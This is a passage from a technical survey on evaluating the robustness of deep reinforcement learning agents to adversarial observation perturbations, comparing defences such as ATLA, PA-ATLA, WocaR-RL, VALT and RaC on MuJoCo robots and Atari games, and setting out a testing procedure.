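Li and colleagues found that agents trained to avoid risk generally have higher certified bounds than agents trained only to maximize average return, especially with large budgets. Beyond some point, more risk aversion makes the agent too cautious and lowers the bound. This held even when they certified only the average return. A higher bound could mean that training raised the worst-case return, or that it produced an agent whose bound is closer to its true worst case. Strong attacks on both kinds of agent would help distinguish these explanations.

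### Reading a bracket

In an invented game with four readings and 200 steps, two agents each earn 1,000 without an attack. All results are for a box budget of 0.05.

| | Proven bound | Under PGD | Under a trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 300 | 900 | 620 |
| Agent B | 450 | 880 | not tested |

A's worst-case return lies between 300 and 620. The upper bound comes from the trained adversary, so the higher PGD score of 900 doesn't narrow the range. B's worst-case return lies between 450 and 880. Both of B's bounds are higher than A's, but the ranges overlap between 450 and 620, so either agent could be more robust. B's upper bound also comes from a one-step attack, and a stronger attack would probably lower it.

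Suppose someone trains an adversary that reduces B's average return to 500, while a tighter proof raises A's lower bound to 550. A's range is then 550 to 620 and B's is 450 to 500, so the ranking has reversed even though neither agent has changed. However, with 50 test episodes and a standard deviation of 200, the margin of error on B's 500 is about 55 points, so B's true average under this attack could be as high as A's bound. With 500 episodes, the margin shrinks to about 18 points, and A is clearly ahead.

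Finally, suppose a smoothing certificate for A guarantees a return of at least 800 when the perturbations have a combined length of at most 0.5. This is consistent with the return of 620 under attack, for two reasons. The box attack's perturbations can have a combined length of 1.4, and the certificate is for a version of A that adds noise to its observations, which is not the version the adversary attacked.

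## Agents trained against learned adversaries

SA-PPO's penalty limits how much false readings can change an agent's actions, but learned adversaries still defeated several SA-PPO agents. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues therefore introduced alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), which can change an agent's plans as well as its sensitivity to false readings. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* gives the example of a valley with two bridges. In clear weather the short, narrow bridge is the better choice, but in fog an agent should take the long, wide one. A penalty on action changes does not account for the outcome of taking each bridge.

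### How alternating training works

ATLA starts with an untrained agent and an untrained SA-RL adversary, then repeats four steps:

1. Freeze the adversary and run the agent on the perturbed observations for a batch of steps.
2. Update the agent with PPO to earn more reward under this adversary.
3. Freeze the new agent and run it for another batch of steps while the adversary perturbs its observations.
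4. Update the adversary with PPO to leave the agent less reward.

The agent and the adversary each get one update per round. The agent's policy and value networks both read the perturbed observation $\hat s$. Zhang and colleagues found that training them on the true state $s$ produced worse agents. For the final test, they discarded the training adversary and trained new ones against the finished agent.

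The agent trained for 5 million steps on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO. It trained for 10 million steps on Ant. Training the adversary takes about the same number of additional steps.

### Why memory helps

While the adversary is frozen, the agent faces a partially observable problem, since different true states can produce the same observation. Suppose a robot moves one cell to the right at each step along a corridor of numbered cells, and the adversary can misreport its position by one cell. A report of 5 could mean cell 4, 5 or 6. If the previous report was 3, the robot was then in cell 2, 3 or 4 and must now be in 3, 4 or 5, so only 4 and 5 fit both reports. If the next report is 7, the robot must be in cell 6.

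This reasoning works against any adversary within the budget. If the agent also knows how a particular adversary $\nu$ behaves, it can update its belief $b$ about the true state with Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s')\propto \nu(\hat s'|s')\sum_s p(s'|s,a)\,b(s)$$

Computing this exactly is impractical for a simulated robot. Zhang and colleagues instead gave the agent an LSTM and trained it on sequences of up to 100 steps so it could learn a useful summary of the past.

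They also added SA-PPO's smoothness penalty to some of these agents. Convex relaxation takes a lot of computation for an LSTM, so they estimated the penalty with two steps of noisy gradient search. The resulting agents therefore have no certificates.

### ATLA's results in 2021

The table gives the lowest average return under any of six attacks, including SA-RL and Robust Sarsa (RS). As with SA-PPO, each figure is for the median of 21 trained agents.

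| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
| PPO trained under the critic attack | 291 | 733 | 447 | −672 |
| SA-PPO | 1,076 | 2,908 | 3,028 | 2,511 |
| ATLA | 976 | 2,213 | 2,170 | 33 |
| ATLA with LSTM | 1,224 | 3,219 | 2,485 | 716 |
| ATLA with LSTM and penalty | 1,772 | 3,239 | 4,806 | 3,765 |

Training against the weak critic attack was of little use, and on Hopper and Walker2d it gave a lower return than no defence at all. Plain ATLA did much better than that on all four robots but worse than SA-PPO. (The paper's text says that plain ATLA beats SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, which its own numbers contradict.)

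Adding the LSTM raised the return on every robot, most on Walker2d. The penalty then added only 20 points on Walker2d, but 2,321 on HalfCheetah and 3,049 on Ant, so it accounted for most of the full method's lead over plain ATLA on HalfCheetah and Ant. The training adversary on Ant may have been too weak for the agent to learn much from it, because Ant has 111 readings and SA-RL adversaries learn slowly with that many.

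Earlier results already suggested that SA-RL was not a sufficient test for these agents. The full ATLA agent scored lower under RS than under SA-RL on Walker2d (3,239 against 3,663) and HalfCheetah (4,806 against 5,058). For ATLA agents, Zhang and colleagues had also restricted the test adversary's learning rates to between 0.3 and 3 times those of the training adversary, so the search stayed close to settings the agent had already faced.

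### PA-AD against ATLA, and PA-ATLA

Sun and colleagues attacked the full ATLA agents with PA-AD. They also trained new agents in alternation with a PA-AD adversary, a method they call PA-ATLA.

| Robot | ATLA, no attack | ATLA, SA-RL | ATLA, PA-AD | PA-ATLA, no attack | PA-ATLA, SA-RL | PA-ATLA, PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,291 | 1,772 | 1,232 | 3,449 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
| Walker2d | 3,842 | 3,663 | 1,224 | 4,178 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
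| HalfCheetah | 6,157 | 5,058 | 2,576 | 6,289 | 4,872 | 3,840 |
| Ant | 5,359 | 3,765 | 220 | 5,469 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

PA-AD cut the ATLA agent's return by 96% on Ant and by 58% to 68% on the other robots. ATLA kept a clear lead over SA-PPO on Hopper and Ant, but its remaining lead on Walker2d and HalfCheetah was within sampling error.

On all four robots, the PA-ATLA agents did better than the ATLA agents under PA-AD but slightly worse under SA-RL. Each kind of agent thus outperformed the other against the kind of adversary it had trained with. On Hopper, the PA-ATLA agent scored almost 1,000 points less under SA-RL than under PA-AD, so a tester who used only PA-AD would have overestimated its worst-case return by at least 65%.

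SA-RL and PA-AD have the same optimum in theory, so these differences come from what each attack actually learns. The agent can learn to correct for the particular errors it sees in training. If the adversary in the corridor always reports a position one cell too far to the right, the agent can subtract one. Against an adversary that reports one cell too far to the left, this agent is wrong by two cells, while an agent without adversarial training is wrong by one.

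Alternation should discourage such shortcuts, because the adversary can change its behaviour in the next round. But it doesn't make the agent steadily more robust. Under the RS attack, the reward of Zhang and colleagues' Hopper agent was 631 after 40% of its training, 3,181 after 80% and 2,244 at the end.

An agent trained against one adversary must therefore be tested against other kinds. Sun and colleagues ran several attacks but ranked the agents by average return across them, which gives random noise as much weight as PA-AD. By that measure, SA-PPO ranks above ATLA on Walker2d, although ATLA has the higher return under the strongest attack.

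### WocaR-RL: worst-case values without an attacker

WocaR-RL, the 2022 method from *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, avoids training an adversary. Besides the ordinary value network, it trains a second network $\underline Q$ to estimate the return under attack. As Andam and colleagues describe it, the training target for $\underline Q(s,a)$ is

$$r+\gamma\min_{\hat a\in A(s')}\underline Q(s',\hat a)$$

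where $A(s')$ contains every action that an allowed perturbation might cause in the next state. Convex relaxation supplies this set, and 50 steps of gradient descent look for its worst member. Loose bounds make the estimate too pessimistic.

Learning from these values can change the agent's plan. In the deterministic version of the earlier two-state example, if a perturbation can cause either action in $s_2$, $\underline Q$ is −10 for going on and 2 for leaving at once. An agent that learns from $\underline Q$ therefore leaves at once.

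WocaR-RL also uses a version of the SA-PPO penalty that gives more weight to states where a wrong action would greatly reduce the reward. Andam and colleagues found that the published code omits these weights.

Independent researchers have tested the method at least twice. In 2025, *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* tested agents trained with the penalty. In 2026, Andam and colleagues trained agents with and without it and ran 2,328 adversaries against each. The table's last column includes RS and, for the 2025 test, several one-step attacks.

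| Test | Robot | No attack | SA-RL | PA-AD | Lowest of all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, with penalty | Hopper | 3,689 | 1,615 | 2,786 | 1,575 |
| 2025, with penalty | Walker2d | 4,579 | 4,238 | 4,127 | 3,791 |
| 2025, with penalty | HalfCheetah | 4,388 | 1,895 | 1,566 | 1,566 |
| 2025, with penalty | Ant | 5,501 | 1,526 | −637 | −637 |
| 2026, no penalty | Hopper | 3,317 | 761 | 727 | 596 |
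| 2026, no penalty | Walker2d | 6,403 | 257 | 284 | 185 |
| 2026, no penalty | HalfCheetah | 5,666 | −89 | 51 | −89 |
| 2026, with penalty | Hopper | 3,147 | 1,280 | 1,218 | 1,151 |
| 2026, with penalty | Walker2d | 4,800 | 4,470 | 4,466 | 4,444 |
| 2026, with penalty | HalfCheetah | 4,786 | 4,469 | 4,458 | 4,397 |

WocaR-RL gave little protection without the penalty, but with it the Walker2d agent kept 93% of its return under the strongest attack. Andam and colleagues offer a two-term upper bound on the lost return as a theoretical reason. WocaR-RL's loss improves one term, and the penalty limits the other, which is the average change in the action distribution. At a discount factor of 0.99, the constant multiplying this second term is about 40,000 times the largest reward, so the bound gives a reason to combine the loss and the penalty but doesn't guarantee any particular return.

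### VALT: computing the adversary from the agent's own values

ATLA's adversary learns from batches of data from one frozen agent. This is a poor fit for off-policy algorithms because they reuse old data and update the agent constantly. The 2025 method, virtual alternative training (VALT), avoids this problem by deriving the adversary from the agent's own value network. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that rewards an agent for varying its actions.

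The derivation uses the symmetry between the two sides, since whatever the agent gains, the adversary loses. Suppose the agent's network $Q(s,a)$ already assumes that the attack will continue. Then the adversary's value for showing $\hat s$ in state $s$ is the negative of the average $Q(s,a)$ over the actions that $\hat s$ provokes, and there is no need for a second value network or for extra steps in the simulator. VALT also charges the adversary for departing from uniform random noise $p$. With one choice of charge, the best adversary is

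$$\nu(\hat s|s)\propto p(\hat s|s)\,e^{-V(s,\hat s)/\alpha}$$

where $V(s,\hat s)$ is the agent's value when it sees $\hat s$ in state $s$. If three equally available observations leave the agent with values of 10, 8 and 5, then at $\alpha=2$ the adversary shows them with probabilities of 6%, 17% and 77%. A smaller $\alpha$ brings it closer to always choosing the worst.

One version, VALT-SOFT, trains a network to imitate this distribution. The other, VALT-EPS, mixes random noise with the worst observation found by gradient search. Training took 0.5 to 3 million steps, while VALT's developers counted 10 to 20 million for ATLA with its adversary. They trained SA-RL and PA-AD adversaries with both PPO and SAC, and the table gives the lower return of the two, averaged over 20 episodes.

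| Robot | Version | No attack | SA-RL | PA-AD | Lowest of all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | EPS | 3,297 | 3,212 | 3,255 | 3,212 |
| Hopper | SOFT | 3,228 | 3,034 | 3,031 | 2,986 |
| Walker2d | EPS | 5,901 | 4,883 | 3,442 | 3,442 |
| Walker2d | SOFT | 5,604 | 5,249 | 4,981 | 4,981 |
| HalfCheetah | EPS | 6,027 | 5,216 | 5,396 | 4,647 |
| HalfCheetah | SOFT | 5,881 | 3,584 | 4,449 | 3,584 |
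| Ant | EPS | 6,332 | 1,738 | 4,585 | 1,487 |
| Ant | SOFT | 6,719 | 3,808 | 3,684 | 2,757 |

The VALT-SOFT agent on Ant, mentioned earlier, lost more to a one-step attack on its critic than to any learned adversary. So did the VALT-EPS agents on HalfCheetah and Ant. VALT trains the critic to predict returns under attack, so the critic's gradient may be unusually useful to an attacker.

The same developers ran these attacks on newly trained agents from other methods. This table gives the lowest return under any attack.

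| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with penalty | 1,528 | 281 | 2,839 | 3,196 |
| ATLA | 1,806 | 2,359 | 3,504 | 2,408 |
| PA-ATLA | 1,020 | 1,625 | 3,235 | 2,700 |
| Ordinary SAC | 2,979 | 337 | −51 | −1,953 |
| SAC with penalty | 2,947 | 5,180 | 2,026 | 68 |
| SAC in alternation with a PPO adversary | 3,198 | 1,343 | 1,823 | −354 |

VALT scored highest on Hopper and HalfCheetah, but simpler agents trained with only the penalty did better on Walker2d and Ant. On Hopper, ordinary SAC without any defence came within 233 points of the best VALT agent, so most of the robustness there seems to come from SAC. Alternating between training the agent and training the adversary did worse than the penalty alone on three of the four robots. The developers suspect this is because the two are hard to keep balanced during training.

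In this test, the agent's score also depended heavily on which algorithm trained the adversary. On Walker2d, PPO with the penalty scored 4,101 under SA-RL and 3,967 under PA-AD when PPO trained the adversaries, but only 293 and 281 when SAC trained them.

ATLA's 2025 figures are higher than Sun and colleagues' on all four robots. On Ant, the figure is 2,408, up from 220. The new ATLA agents may be more robust, or the new adversaries may be weaker. The results for undefended PPO agents on Ant suggest weaker adversaries, because the agents' return fell only to −404, compared with −2,580 in the earlier test. However, the PPO agents also differ between the two tests. PA-ATLA did worse in 2025 than in Sun and colleagues' own test on every robot, and on Hopper SA-RL was again more damaging than PA-AD.

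### Defences without scores under learned adversaries

Adversarial training can also fail because the attack is too strong for the agent to learn. If the adversary blinds an agent on a narrow bridge that it has to cross, the agent always falls and learns nothing. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits the attack so that the agent can still achieve its best return under the worst attack, plus at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between that and its best return without an attack. If the best possible return from some state is 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst one, then with $\alpha=0.6$ the attack must leave at least $20+0.6\times80=68$ achievable. A learned critic estimates how strong an attack this permits in each state.

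On HalfCheetah, agents trained with $\alpha=0.6$ did well over a wide range of attack strengths. Agents trained at one fixed strength did well at that strength and worse at much weaker or stronger ones, so an agent can adapt to an attack's size as well as its kind. But Schott and colleagues tested only with random noise and gradient attacks, and they limited the perturbation's Euclidean length. A learned adversary would be an especially relevant test because it could attack at full strength in the states where the training adversary mostly attacked weakly.

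*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) presents a method for training Atari agents that reduces the largest error in their Q-values, measured against the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. An ordinary DQN agent reduces the average error, but an adversary may exploit a few badly estimated states even when the average is good. The paper's PGD and MinBest scores do not show how the agents would perform under SA-RL or PA-AD unless every action has a certificate.

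### The 2026 methods and a larger search for adversaries

Andam and colleagues introduced two further defences in September 2026. Advis estimates the return under attack from ordinary training episodes. It uses proven bounds on the network's output to calculate the factor by which an attack could lower the probability of each good action or raise that of each bad one. It then multiplies these factors over successive steps and weights the rewards by the product. If an attack could halve the probability of each of three good actions in a row, the rewards that follow are multiplied by one eighth. Such products quickly shrink towards zero or become very large, so Advis works with short stretches of an episode and raises the budget gradually. However, it classifies actions as good or bad using values estimated without an attack, so it can repeat the mistake that one-step attacks make in the two-state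 example.

The other defence, RaC, is the automatically adjusted weight that gave SA-PPO its large gain on Walker2d, reported earlier. RaC-Radial applies the same idea to RADIAL's loss combined with the penalty.

| Robot | Agent | No attack | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | ATLA | 3,261 | 869 | 1,452 | 896 |
| Hopper | PA-ATLA | 3,106 | 615 | 772 | 856 |
| Hopper | Advis | 2,600 | 1,613 | 1,569 | 1,642 |
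| Hopper | RaC-Radial | 2,617 | 1,526 | 1,487 | 1,525 |
| Walker2d | ATLA | 6,132 | 222 | 379 | 418 |
| Walker2d | PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 |
| Walker2d | Advis | 4,627 | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 |
| Walker2d | RaC-Radial | 5,585 | 4,849 | 4,845 | 4,644 |
| HalfCheetah | ATLA | 5,401 | 974 | 343 | 447 |
| HalfCheetah | PA-ATLA | 4,294 | 2,577 | 1,934 | 2,115 |
| HalfCheetah | Advis | 4,781 | 4,119 | 4,282 | 4,111 |
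| HalfCheetah | RaC-Radial | 5,903 | 4,681 | 3,728 | 4,510 |

The ATLA and PA-ATLA agents in this table had neither memory nor the penalty and trained for only 2 million steps, so their low returns are weak evidence about the full methods. Still, the PA-ATLA agent on Walker2d clearly adapted to its training adversary. It kept most of its return under SA-RL and PA-AD but lost 72% under RS.

The figures are interquartile means, which leave out the lowest and highest quarters of the episodes. An agent that earned 5,000 in 80% of its episodes and nothing in the rest would have an interquartile mean of 5,000 and a true average of 4,000. The standard deviation for RaC-Radial on Walker2d is between 1,333 and 2,002, so its true average under attack could be well below 4,644.

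### The best defences on each robot

The returns for VALT, Advis and RaC come from their own developers. The 2025 and 2026 tests use different attacks, simulator setups and averaging methods, so small differences between their results are not meaningful.

On Hopper, SAC agents keep about 3,000 points or more with or without a special defence, while the best PPO agents in the two recent tests keep at most 1,800. On HalfCheetah, the version of RaC that uses SA-PPO's penalty with an automatically adjusted weight keeps the most points, 4,802. Another version of RaC, which uses worst-case values much as WocaR-RL does, keeps 4,670, and VALT-EPS keeps 4,647. The two RaC results are better supported than the VALT-EPS result because they come from a much larger search for adversaries.

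SAC with the penalty has the highest figure on Walker2d, 5,180, followed by VALT-SOFT with 4,981. RaC-Radial and WocaR-RL with the penalty kept 4,644 and 4,444, each against 2,328 adversaries. None of the four trains a separate attacker. VALT-SOFT trains against a computed adversary, and the other three use some form of the smoothness penalty.

Results on Ant are the least settled. PPO with the penalty kept a reward of 3,196 under attack in the 2025 test, but Sun and colleagues had reduced an SA-PPO agent's reward to −1,296. PA-ATLA has the most consistent record on Ant, with 2,986 in its developers' test and 2,700 in the outside test, about half of what it earns without an attack.

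## How an attack evaluation should be run

A tester who trains a single SA-RL adversary can easily mistake an undefended robot for a robust one. Sun and colleagues trained SA-RL and PA-AD adversaries on Walker2d with the usual budget of 0.05, using 216 combinations of settings such as learning rates. The ordinary PPO agent earns 4,472 without an attack, and they compared their results with its return of 1,086 under attack. Only one of the 216 SA-RL combinations brought the return to between 1,000 and 2,000. Most left it between 4,000 and 4,500, so those adversaries had learned almost nothing. With PA-AD, about a tenth of the combinations brought the return to between 500 and 1,000, and another tenth to between 1,000 and 2,000.

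### How many adversaries to train

If a tester picks ten of these settings at random, the chance of including the one good SA-RL setting is about 5%, while the chance of getting at least one PA-AD result below 2,000 is about 90%. Even a random pick of 100 SA-RL settings would include the good one less than half the time. At the training speeds that Sun and colleagues measured, all 216 SA-RL runs would take about 17 days on one graphics card, and ten PA-AD runs would take less than 15 hours.

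The published figures therefore come from large searches, with 100 to 200 SA-RL adversaries, 30 Robust Sarsa (RS) value functions or 50 PA-AD adversaries per agent. But a large search can still cover the wrong range. For agents trained without an adversary, Zhang and colleagues chose the test adversary's learning rates from between 0.3 and 3 times the agent's own. Their Ant agent's value network had a learning rate of 0.00001, 25 times lower than on Hopper, so the adversary's value network had a rate of at most 0.00003. This may partly explain why SA-RL did much less damage than PA-AD on Ant. The learning algorithm also matters, since PPO and SAC adversaries gave different results in the 2025 test of VALT.

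A tester can check whether the search ran long enough by recording the lowest return found after 10, 20, 50 and 100 adversaries. If it is still falling at the end, the search stopped too early. A flat line is weaker evidence that it ran long enough, because a tester searching the Walker2d grid in random order would reach the good SA-RL setting only around the 108th try on average. Trying a different kind of attack is often a better use of time than running more of the same one. For example, RS reduced the same PPO agent's return to 1,336 with only 30 value functions.

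When testers compare two defences, they need to attack each one with the same number of adversaries, drawn from equally wide ranges of settings. Otherwise the defence that faced the smaller search will tend to look better.

### Which trained agents to attack

Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents and reported the median one to avoid presenting a lucky run. However, they ranked the agents only by attacks weaker than SA-RL, then ran SA-RL on the median agent alone.

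The median agent under weak attacks may not be typical under a strong one. Suppose three agents earn 3,000, 3,500 and 4,000 under RS, and 2,500, 900 and 2,800 respectively under a learned adversary. A tester who selects the median agent under RS and reports its reward under the learned adversary would report 900, although the median under that adversary is 2,500. With other numbers, the same procedure could make the method look too good.

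Later papers also report a median, but from fewer runs. Sun, Gao and Weng trained 15 PPO agents per method in *Breaking the Barrier* (2024). Liang, Sun and colleagues trained ten in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (2023), so no single agent was the median. Andam and colleagues reported the best agent instead, which shows what a method can achieve but overstates what a user should expect from one training run.

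It would be better to run learned adversaries on all the agents and report the spread. With 21 agents, the range from the sixth-lowest to the sixth-highest return has a 97% chance of containing the method's true median. Training ten PA-AD adversaries against each of 21 Walker2d agents would take about 13 days on one of Sun and colleagues' graphics cards. If that takes too long, a tester can attack every fourth agent in the ranking, which still gives more information than attacking one.

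### Sampling noise and the lowest of many results

On Hopper, the SA-PPO agent earned 1,076 under SA-RL and 1,130 under RS. Zhang and colleagues count this among the results in which SA-RL beats every other attack. But the returns under SA-RL had a standard deviation of 791 over 50 episodes, which gives a standard error of

$$\frac{791}{\sqrt{50}}\approx 112$$

The gap of 54 points is half of that, so it doesn't show which attack is stronger. A gap of this size would take about 860 episodes to reach two standard errors.

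The large standard deviation also suggests that the average doesn't describe a typical episode. The agent would have the same average and standard deviation if it earned its full 3,700 in one episode out of twelve and about 840 in the others. In that case, SA-RL would do more damage than RS in most episodes and fail completely in a few. A histogram of the 50 returns would show whether this happened.

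Keeping the lowest result from many adversaries biases the estimate downward. Suppose 50 adversaries are equally strong, and each one's measured average return has a standard error of 112. The lowest of the 50 averages will typically be about 250 points below the true value by chance. With 200 adversaries, it will be about 310 points below. This makes the agent look less robust than it is, and the reported figure may even be lower than the worst-case return, so it is no longer a valid upper bound on that return. The bias is much smaller when one adversary is clearly stronger than the rest, as in the SA-RL search on Walker2d.

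After using one set of episodes to pick the strongest adversary, the tester should run that adversary on new episodes with new random seeds and report only the average from the new episodes, so that luck in the first set cannot bias the result. With a standard deviation of 791, the average over 500 new episodes has a standard error of 35. At up to 1,000 steps each, these episodes take at most 500,000 simulator steps, a quarter of the number needed to train one adversary on Hopper. A tester who picks the most robust of several agents should also retest that agent, because its first score is probably too high.

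### Attacks that fit the defence

Some defended agents have memory, add noise to their observations, or filter observations before they reach the policy network. The attack has to target the complete agent. For SA-RL this is fairly simple, because the tester can treat the frozen agent, including its noise and filters, as part of the environment. Against an agent with memory, the adversary needs either its own memory or the agent's internal state as an extra input.

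Gradient attacks need more adjustment, as does PA-AD, because its actor follows gradients. Sun, Gao and Weng demonstrate this on S-DQN, their smoothed agent for Atari games. At each step, S-DQN adds different Gaussian noise to several copies of the image. A second network removes most of the noise, and the agent takes the action that an ordinary Q-network scores highest on the most copies. Ordinary PGD computes its gradient without the noise. The adapted version, smoothed PGD, adds noise to the image first and then computes the gradient through the denoiser and the Q-network. The table gives average scores at a budget of 0.05, or nearly 13 brightness levels.

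| Game | No attack | PGD | Smoothed PGD | PA-AD | Smoothed PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 18.6 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 | 19.8 | 13.0 |
| RoadRunner | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On average, ordinary PGD removed 23.6% of the reward and smoothed PGD removed 61.8%. Smoothing raised the reward lost to PA-AD from 48.1% to 55.4%. Smoothed PGD plans only one step at a time but did more damage than either version of PA-AD, so fitting the attack to the defence mattered more here than planning ahead. This result also shows that the PA-AD adversary on Freeway was far from optimal.

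The adapted attack changes which agent looks best. On Freeway at this budget, RADIAL-DQN scored 21.0 under PGD and S-DQN scored 32.0, but smoothed PGD reduced S-DQN's score to 6.6. Sun, Gao and Weng also trained versions of S-DQN that were more robust. One of them, built on a RADIAL network, scored 32.0 under the adapted attack.

RADIAL-DQN's score of 21.0 is less impressive than it seems, though. In the same tests, four older Q-networks with smoothing added only after training each averaged 22.2 on Freeway without an attack, and three of them still scored 22.2 under attack at budgets up to 0.03. They probably moved up regardless of the traffic. No observation attack can hurt a policy that ignores its observations, so testers should include such a policy as a baseline. An agent that scores about the same as this baseline under attack has shown little useful robustness.

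For smoothed PPO agents on Walker2d and Hopper, adapting the attacks made no clear difference. The adapted versions were slightly weaker in six of eight comparisons, and Sun, Gao and Weng returned to the original attacks. Adaptation could hardly have helped SA-RL, because it uses no gradient through the agent. A PPO agent's torques may also vary smoothly enough that the gradient at the true observation approximates the gradient under noise well.

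In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) protect a trained robot with two recurrent networks. One tries to reconstruct recent observations and flags an observation if any reading differs too much from the reconstruction. The other replaces flagged observations with estimates of the true ones. In the first round of tests, the attacks targeted only the original policy, and the defence restored much of the lost return. An Ant agent trained with TD3, an algorithm for deterministic policies, earned 603 under the MAD attack without the defence and 3,516 with it.

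Xiong and colleagues then adapted the attacks to the defence. They ran the gradient attacks through the denoiser and the policy together, and added a term to the attack objective that rewarded perturbations the detector would miss. They also trained a new SA-RL adversary with the defence in place. The largest further loss was 28%, for the same Ant agent under MAD.

However, the return was higher under the adapted attack than under the original one in 23 of the 40 comparisons. Under MAD, the return of a TD3 agent on Hopper was 63% higher. An attacker who knows about the defence can always reuse the old perturbations, so the worst-case return cannot rise. Apart from sampling noise, the 23 increases therefore mean that the search failed to find perturbations as strong as the original ones. Xiong and colleagues attribute the increases to the randomness in both filters and the difficulty of fooling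 the detector and the policy at once. Averaging the gradient over several random draws might help with the randomness. Some runs could also drop the detector term and attack the denoiser without trying to avoid detection, since detection only switches the denoiser on. The figure to report for each agent is its lowest return across the original and adapted attacks.

### What RoAd-RL tests

A shared benchmark could spare researchers much of this work. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) provides a library that runs any combination of agent, attack and filter through the same test. Its benchmark covers DQN, PPO and SAC agents on LunarLander and on highway-v0, a driving simulation. It runs each of 192 combinations for 120 episodes at each of five budgets from 0 to 0.05, or 115,200 episodes in total.

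RoAd-RL uses three attacks, FGSM, PGD and JSMA, none of which is a learned adversary. JSMA changes only the few readings that most influence the output. Mohan and colleagues leave certified methods and adversarial training to future work, so the benchmark does not yet test the kinds of agents for which SA-RL and PA-AD mattered most.

The attacks are also not adapted to the filters. Each attack changes the observation using gradients through the policy alone, and the filter then processes the result. The most successful filter averages the last three observations. Against PGD, it raised the SAC agent's score on LunarLander from 0.59 to 0.75 of its normal level. If a perturbation alternates between +0.05 and −0.05, averaging shrinks it to about 0.017, but if the attacker holds it at +0.05, it gets through in full. An attack that took the averaging into account could exploit this, so 0.75 may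 be too optimistic.

The scoring can hide a collapse as well. RoAd-RL divides the area under the curve of return against budget by the area for an agent that keeps its normal return at every budget. An agent that keeps its full return up to a budget of 0.025 and has none left at 0.05 still scores 0.75. On highway-v0, the PPO agent scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and with every filter. It may be robust, but a policy that ignores its observations would also produce identical scores.

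For continuous actions, RoAd-RL limits the perturbation's Euclidean length instead of each reading. On highway-v0, which has 25 readings, a limit of $\epsilon = 0.05$ allows perturbations only a fifth as long as the same limit on each reading would. The undefended SAC agent lost nothing there, but it faced a much smaller perturbation than agents tested with the same $\epsilon$ on each reading.

### Testing beyond one budget

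An agent can pass at one budget and fail at a slightly larger one. In Sun, Gao and Weng's tests on Pong, RADIAL-DQN scored 20.0 points under PGD with a budget of 0.02 and −20.2 with a budget of 0.03. Testing at several budgets shows where such a drop begins and helps expose weak attacks, which may do less damage as the budget grows.

Perturbations can also be linked over time. A miscalibrated sensor, for example, tends to be wrong in the same direction from one moment to the next. Liang and colleagues therefore limit how much the perturbation $p_t$ may change between steps, in addition to its size:

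$$\|p_t\|\le\epsilon,\qquad \|p_{t+1}-p_t\|\le\bar\epsilon$$

They usually set $\bar\epsilon=\epsilon/5$, so a reading's error takes ten steps to move from one end of its range to the other. In their tests, robots trained with WocaR-RL kept their basic balance under ordinary learned attacks but tended to fall to one side under linked ones.

Every linked perturbation also satisfies $\|p_t\|\le\epsilon$, so a certificate for the usual budget covers linked attacks, and an optimal ordinary adversary would do at least as much damage as any linked one. If a linked attack lowers the return further than the ordinary attacks tried, the search for ordinary adversaries was incomplete. Liang and colleagues suggest that the extra limit helps by leaving fewer perturbations to search, and a steady push in one direction is often what topples a robot. Linked attacks are therefore worth adding to any test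 at the usual budget.

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHIFT, an attack that goes outside the budget. It uses a diffusion model, a network that builds an image by removing noise in many small steps. The model learns to generate the next frame of a game from the preceding ones. During an attack, the gradient of the agent's Q-values steers the model towards frames that make the agent choose an action that is harmful in the true state. Another network keeps the frames realistic. In a driving simulator, SHIFT can remove a pedestrian from the camera image while leaving the rest of the street almost unchanged.

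On Pong, SHIFT reduced SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN agents to −21, the lowest possible score. SA-DQN fell to −20.8 even when SHIFT attacked only the quarter of steps where the choice of action mattered most. These results are consistent with SA-DQN's certificates, which cover only changes of at most 1/255 per pixel, because erasing an object usually changes its pixels by far more. In Sun, Gao and Weng's earlier tests, ordinary PGD with a budget of 0.02 reduced an SA-DQN agent to −19.4 on Pong, so the collapse does not require realistic fake frames.

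SHIFT reveals more about defences that withstand large ordinary attacks. DP-DQN, which uses a diffusion model to clean its observations, scored 29.0 on Freeway under PA-AD with a budget of 15/255. One version of SHIFT reduced the score to 21.8, and another, which shows the agent a consistent but imaginary sequence of events, reduced it to 10.6. Sun, Liu and colleagues conclude that ordinary attacks barely change what an image means, even with a large budget.

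A perturbation can be far outside the box and still have a small Euclidean length. Changing ten pixels of an Atari image by 25 brightness levels might erase a ball, yet its length is 0.31, slightly less than that of changing every pixel by one level. A certificate for Euclidean length could cover this change, but a box certificate at 1/255 does not. Testers should therefore report results outside the certified set separately and give the perturbation's size in both norms.

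### A procedure for testing

1. Before running any attack, fix the norm, the budget, the scaling of the observations and the starting states. Test the complete agent, with its memory, noise and filters.
2. Train at least ten agents per method. Measure their returns without an attack, and compare them with a policy that ignores its observations.
3. Run random noise and several one-step attacks on every agent. If a gradient attack does less damage than random noise, repair it before going on.
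4. Train SA-RL and PA-AD adversaries against all the agents, or against a sample from across the ranking. Search the same wide range of settings for each defence, and include attacks fitted to it.
5. Record the lowest return as the search grows, and continue until it has stopped falling for both kinds of adversary.
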